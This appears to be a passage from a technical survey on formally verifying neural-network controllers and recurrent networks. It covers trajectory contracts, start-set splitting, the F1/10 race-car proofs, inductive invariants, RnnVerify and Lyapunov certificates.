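| 20 | 1 | 19 | 60 |

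The first few cuts give nearly all of the saving, but every cut adds a contract that someone has to find. The queries don't depend on each other's answers, so four machines could finish the four-part proof in 243 units. Extending the horizon to 40 steps would only double the total.

The calculation assumes that all queries of the same depth are equally hard, but surplus states in a contract can make the next part harder, as with per-step abstraction. Checking the end of a part can also add queries. A box with p state variables has 2p sides, and a trajectory could leave through any of them, so a solver that handles one side at a time needs up to 2p queries per part. With four state variables, that multiplies the total by at most eight.

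### Contracts that are too wide or too narrow

The one-ReLU system from earlier, x' = 1.5x − ReLU(x − 1) with start set [0.4, 0.64], shows how precise a contract may have to be. The bad states are those with x ≥ 1.95. The true range is [1.35, 1.72] after three steps and about [1.84, 1.93] after five, so the system is safe for five steps.

The trajectory can be cut after step 3, with the contract [1.3, u]. The proof of the first part succeeds only if u is at least 1.72. Two more steps take the state u to 1.5 + u/4, which stays below 1.95 only if u is less than 1.8. Any u between these limits gives a proof. With u = 1.85, the query for the second part returns SAT, although the contract contains no bad state and the system is safe.

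If the first part fails because a trajectory ends outside the contract, that trajectory is real and the contract is too narrow. A failure in a later part may be a false alarm, because the counterexample may begin in a state that can't be reached from the start set. Checking whether it can be reached may take a deeper query. The usual response is to shrink the contract and check the parts on both sides again, but sometimes no contract of a given shape works. For example, every box that contains all the reachable states may also contain some dangerous ones.

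### Splitting the start set

A verifier can also divide the start set into regions and prove the whole trajectory for each region. This leaves the unrolling depth unchanged, but it helps because the states in a small region are more likely to stay on the same side of each ReLU's threshold.

In the one-ReLU system, only the third copy is unstable, and its phase depends on whether the start state is above or below 4/9. Splitting the start set at 4/9 determines every phase at every depth if the bounds are tight. In the tent map, however, determining every phase at depth k requires 2^k regions, so splitting takes no less work than searching through the phases.

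The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as with the grid that Cai and colleagues used. Ten intervals per variable give 100 regions for two variables but a million for six. Because the regions are independent, a verifier can check them in parallel, or it can share conflict clauses between them, as in the input-splitting test by Elsaleh and colleagues. A verifier can also combine cutting in time with splitting the start set by dividing each contract into regions.

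### A race car on any track

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, did both for a simulated model of the F1/10, a small autonomous race car. The car drives between walls 1.5 metres apart at up to 2.4 metres per second, and the controller sets the steering angle ten times a second. The controller receives only the distances to the walls along 21 laser rays, not the car's position. Tracks consist of straight segments and 90- or 120-degree turns to the left or right, in any order.

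The contracts apply where two segments meet. Any segment may follow any other, so all five types share one entry region, and the exit region of each type has to fit inside it. For each type, the verifier has to prove that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without touching a wall. Proofs for the five types cover every track built from them, however long. The car uses different networks for different turns, and others to recognise which segment it is in. Each proof covers the complete controller, including when it misidentifies the segment.

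An algorithm proposes the regions from simulations:

1. Start with a small box for each entry and exit region.
2. Simulate the car from random states in these boxes. If it finishes a segment outside the exit box, enlarge that box to include the final state, and enlarge the entry box of the next segment to match.
3. If a box would have to include a state from which the car crashes, give up. Otherwise, repeat with new simulations.

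The result is only a guess until the verifier proves it. The entry region found this way was 8 centimetres wide, with headings spanning about a third of a degree. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged it slightly for the proofs. They had also trained the controllers to fit the contracts by rewarding them for staying near the middle of the track. They repeated the procedure three or four times with different rewards until a proof succeeded. An already trained controller may never return to such a narrow region.

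The coordinates of the regions imply a path of roughly 12 metres through a right-angle turn, or about 50 decisions. The verifier passed over-approximations forward in time instead of unrolling these decisions into one query. The networks use tanh, a smooth function without separate phases, but the verifier still had to follow separate cases, for instance when a laser ray might hit either of two walls. To keep the over-approximations small, Ivanov and colleagues split the entry region for each turn into 1,000 boxes.

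| Segment | Boxes | Average cases per box | Average time per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 1,000 | 8.2 | 5.8 hours |
| 90 degrees left | 1,000 | 6.8 | 7.1 hours |
| 120 degrees right | 1,000 | 12.2 | 12.2 hours |
| 120 degrees left | 1,000 | 14.6 | 11.4 hours |
| Straight, from entry | 20 | 1.4 | 56 minutes |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 1.0 | 2 minutes |

These times add up to about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if every core was always busy. The networks took only about 5% of the time for each turn, and most of the rest went to the car's motion and the laser measurements.

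Much of the total comes from uncertainty about how far the car is into a segment when the controller first responds to it. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so this distance may be up to 24 centimetres. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, each turn needed 20 boxes instead of 1,000, and each box took between a quarter and two fifths of the time. The delay therefore made the four turns take about 175 times as long to verify. Laser measurements added even more time. For a controller that receives the car's true state, a turn needed only 24 boxes, and each took under five minutes.

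Straight segments can have any length, so their proof needs a part that repeats. The proof shows that the car reaches a certain region and then returns to it after a fixed number of steps, further along the track and without hitting a wall in between. A simpler proof that the car never leaves a narrow region would fail, because a car that points slightly to the right drifts out before the controller brings it back.

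Ivanov and colleagues showed that proofs of parts about 50 steps long can be combined into a proof with no limit on the horizon. They didn't try to verify a whole track in one piece, so their experiment doesn't measure how much time the contracts saved.

### One contract for every step

The same contract can serve after every step if it is an invariant (a set that no trajectory leaves) that contains the start set and no bad state. One query of depth 1 is then enough for a proof. In the one-ReLU system with bad states x ≥ 2, the interval [0.4, 2) is such a set.

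*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2024) takes the invariant as given and splits the single step into two parts, the controller and the environment. A specialised network verifier can then handle the controller, and an SMT solver can handle the environment. The contract between the two parts has to relate actions to states. Suppose a counter runs from 0 to 3, and the controller outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset the counter, which it does at 3. A contract that only lists the possible outputs, −1 and 1, also allows −1 at state 3, so the counter could reach 4 and the proof would fail.

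Their algorithm finds this contract automatically. It bounds the controller's outputs over the whole invariant and checks whether any of these outputs could take the state outside it. If so, it halves the invariant along every variable and repeats the check on each piece. If every combination of state and output in a piece leads outside the invariant, the proposed invariant is wrong.

Zhou and Tripakis tested their algorithm on a system in which a controller steers an object through a two-dimensional maze. They used 18 controllers, each with two layers of 32 to 1,024 ReLUs. For half of them, the object's speed varied randomly. The algorithm settled every case in under six seconds. The SMT solver Z3, given the whole step as one query, took at least 40 seconds for the smallest networks and more than an hour for all networks with more than 56 ReLUs per layer. Part of this speedup comes from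 using a specialised tool for the network, since Z3 is a general-purpose solver.

For one controller, the algorithm showed that the proposed set was not an invariant, which leaves open whether that controller is safe. The maze was also a fairly easy problem. The per-step tool NNV completed a 50-step analysis of the largest controller in a few seconds, although it failed on some of the other controllers. Halving a region along every state variable produced four pieces in the maze, but would produce 1,024 with ten state variables.

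### Replacing the copies of a recurrent network

Jacoby and colleagues use an invariant to avoid unrolling recurrent networks. Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for limits on the memory that hold at every step, and lets these limits stand in for all the earlier copies:

1. Turn each memory unit into an ordinary input of the network, and add one more input for the time t. The result is a feed-forward network with only one extra neuron, whatever the number of steps.
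2. Guess a lower and an upper limit for each memory unit, both proportional to t − 1. At t = 1 they are zero, which matches the memory's starting value.
3. Ask Marabou whether the limits can hold at time t and fail at t + 1. UNSAT proves that they hold throughout. If the answer is SAT, loosen them.
4. Ask Marabou whether the network can violate the property at any t up to the horizon, with any memory values within the limits. UNSAT proves the property. If the answer is SAT, tighten the limits and return to step 3.

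In the earlier one-neuron example, where each input adds at most 3, the limit 3(t − 1) on the memory passes the check in step 3. This limit keeps the output to at most 3t, so step 4 proves that the output stays below 16 for five time steps.

A binary search finds the best limits when a layer has one memory unit. When it has several, changing one unit's limit can invalidate the others, so RnnVerify uses a MILP to choose them together. The MILP covers every time step but only one layer at a time, and solving it was never the slowest part of the experiments.

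Jacoby and colleagues compared RnnVerify with the unrolling tool RNSVerify on a small speaker-recognition network. They checked whether a slight change to a recording could make the second most likely speaker overtake the first. Both tools returned UNSAT on every query from 2 to 20 steps, but the unrolling tool slowed down much more as steps increased. At 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds and RNSVerify hadn't finished after 24 hours. Later unrolled encodings are more compact than RNSVerify's, so the gap might be smaller today.

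Tran and colleagues later questioned these results. Their exact method found that the small network was not robust at 20 steps for 12 of the 25 recordings. They counted a change to any other speaker, not just the second most likely one, which could explain the disagreement. RNSVerify, an exact tool, gave the same answers as RnnVerify, which supports that explanation. However, Tran and colleagues also report that RnnVerify still declared all 25 recordings robust when they made the allowed change 100 times as large, which is hard to believe.

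### Where linear limits fail

On six larger networks, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries and left 931 undecided. The table shows how many of the 25 recordings RnnVerify proved robust at selected depths. "4 + 2" means four memory units in one layer and two in the next.

| Steps | 2 units | 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 + 2 | 4 + 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
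| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 2 |

The proofs failed because the limits on the memory widen in proportion to time, whereas Jacoby and colleagues observe that the actual values usually don't grow much. A limit that levels off would fit better, but the tool can only search for linear ones. Solver time was not the obstacle, since between 5 and 20 steps the average time fell for three of the networks and grew by a factor of at most 1.17 per step for the others.

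Tran and colleagues used star sets to show that many of the undecided recordings were robust. At 20 steps, their approximate method proved 25 recordings robust for the network with four memory units and 17 for the one with eight, while RnnVerify proved 12 and 2. They proved a stricter property, so their proofs also settle the original queries. The tighter sets took longer to compute as the number of steps increased. For the 4 + 4 network at 20 steps, the star-set method proved 21 recordings robust, compared with 8 for RnnVerify, but took 509 seconds on average instead of 2.6.

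### Contracts for controllers with memory

When the recurrent network is a controller, a contract has to cover the network's memory as well as the state of the environment, because two runs can reach the same state with different memories and then choose different actions.

The 2026 method by Zhang and Xu would suit contracts in other respects. It computes the set of all pairs of a start state and the state it leads to after t steps. A verifier could compute this set once and reuse it for every part of the same length. The set can also be used to trace end states back to start states. For their two-cart system, Zhang and Xu chose a small unsafe region and computed exactly which start states lead into it by the last step. A contract would have to exclude those states.

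However, their pairs assume that the memory starts at zero, which is true at the beginning of a run but not at a later contract. They say the method extends easily to other starting values. The pairs would then have to include the memory, and the two-cart system has 12 memory units and four state variables. Even halving the range of each of these 16 quantities would produce 65,536 regions. Pairs that cover a large set of start states also involve more unstable ReLUs, so Zhang and Xu recommend computing forward from the actual start set for safety proofs.

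### Why induction and certificates have no horizon

A proof by invariant has no horizon because it never refers to a particular time step. The same is true of k-induction, which the whiRL 2.0 proofs for Aurora use, and of certificates such as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state, and the verifier proves that the number falls at each step until the system reaches its target. In the one-ReLU system, V(x) = 2 − x works for states from 0.4 up to 2. It falls at every step but stays above zero, so the state approaches 2 without reaching it. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) applies this approach to deep reinforcement learning, using certificates that also keep the system away from bad states. The query needs only one step of the loop, but someone must first find a suitable function. This often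 means training another network, which then becomes part of the query. The condition must also hold at every state in the chosen region, including states that no real run visits. Ivanov and colleagues warn that establishing it can be intractable when the state has many variables. k-induction needs no such function, but it may need a larger k and therefore more copies of the network.
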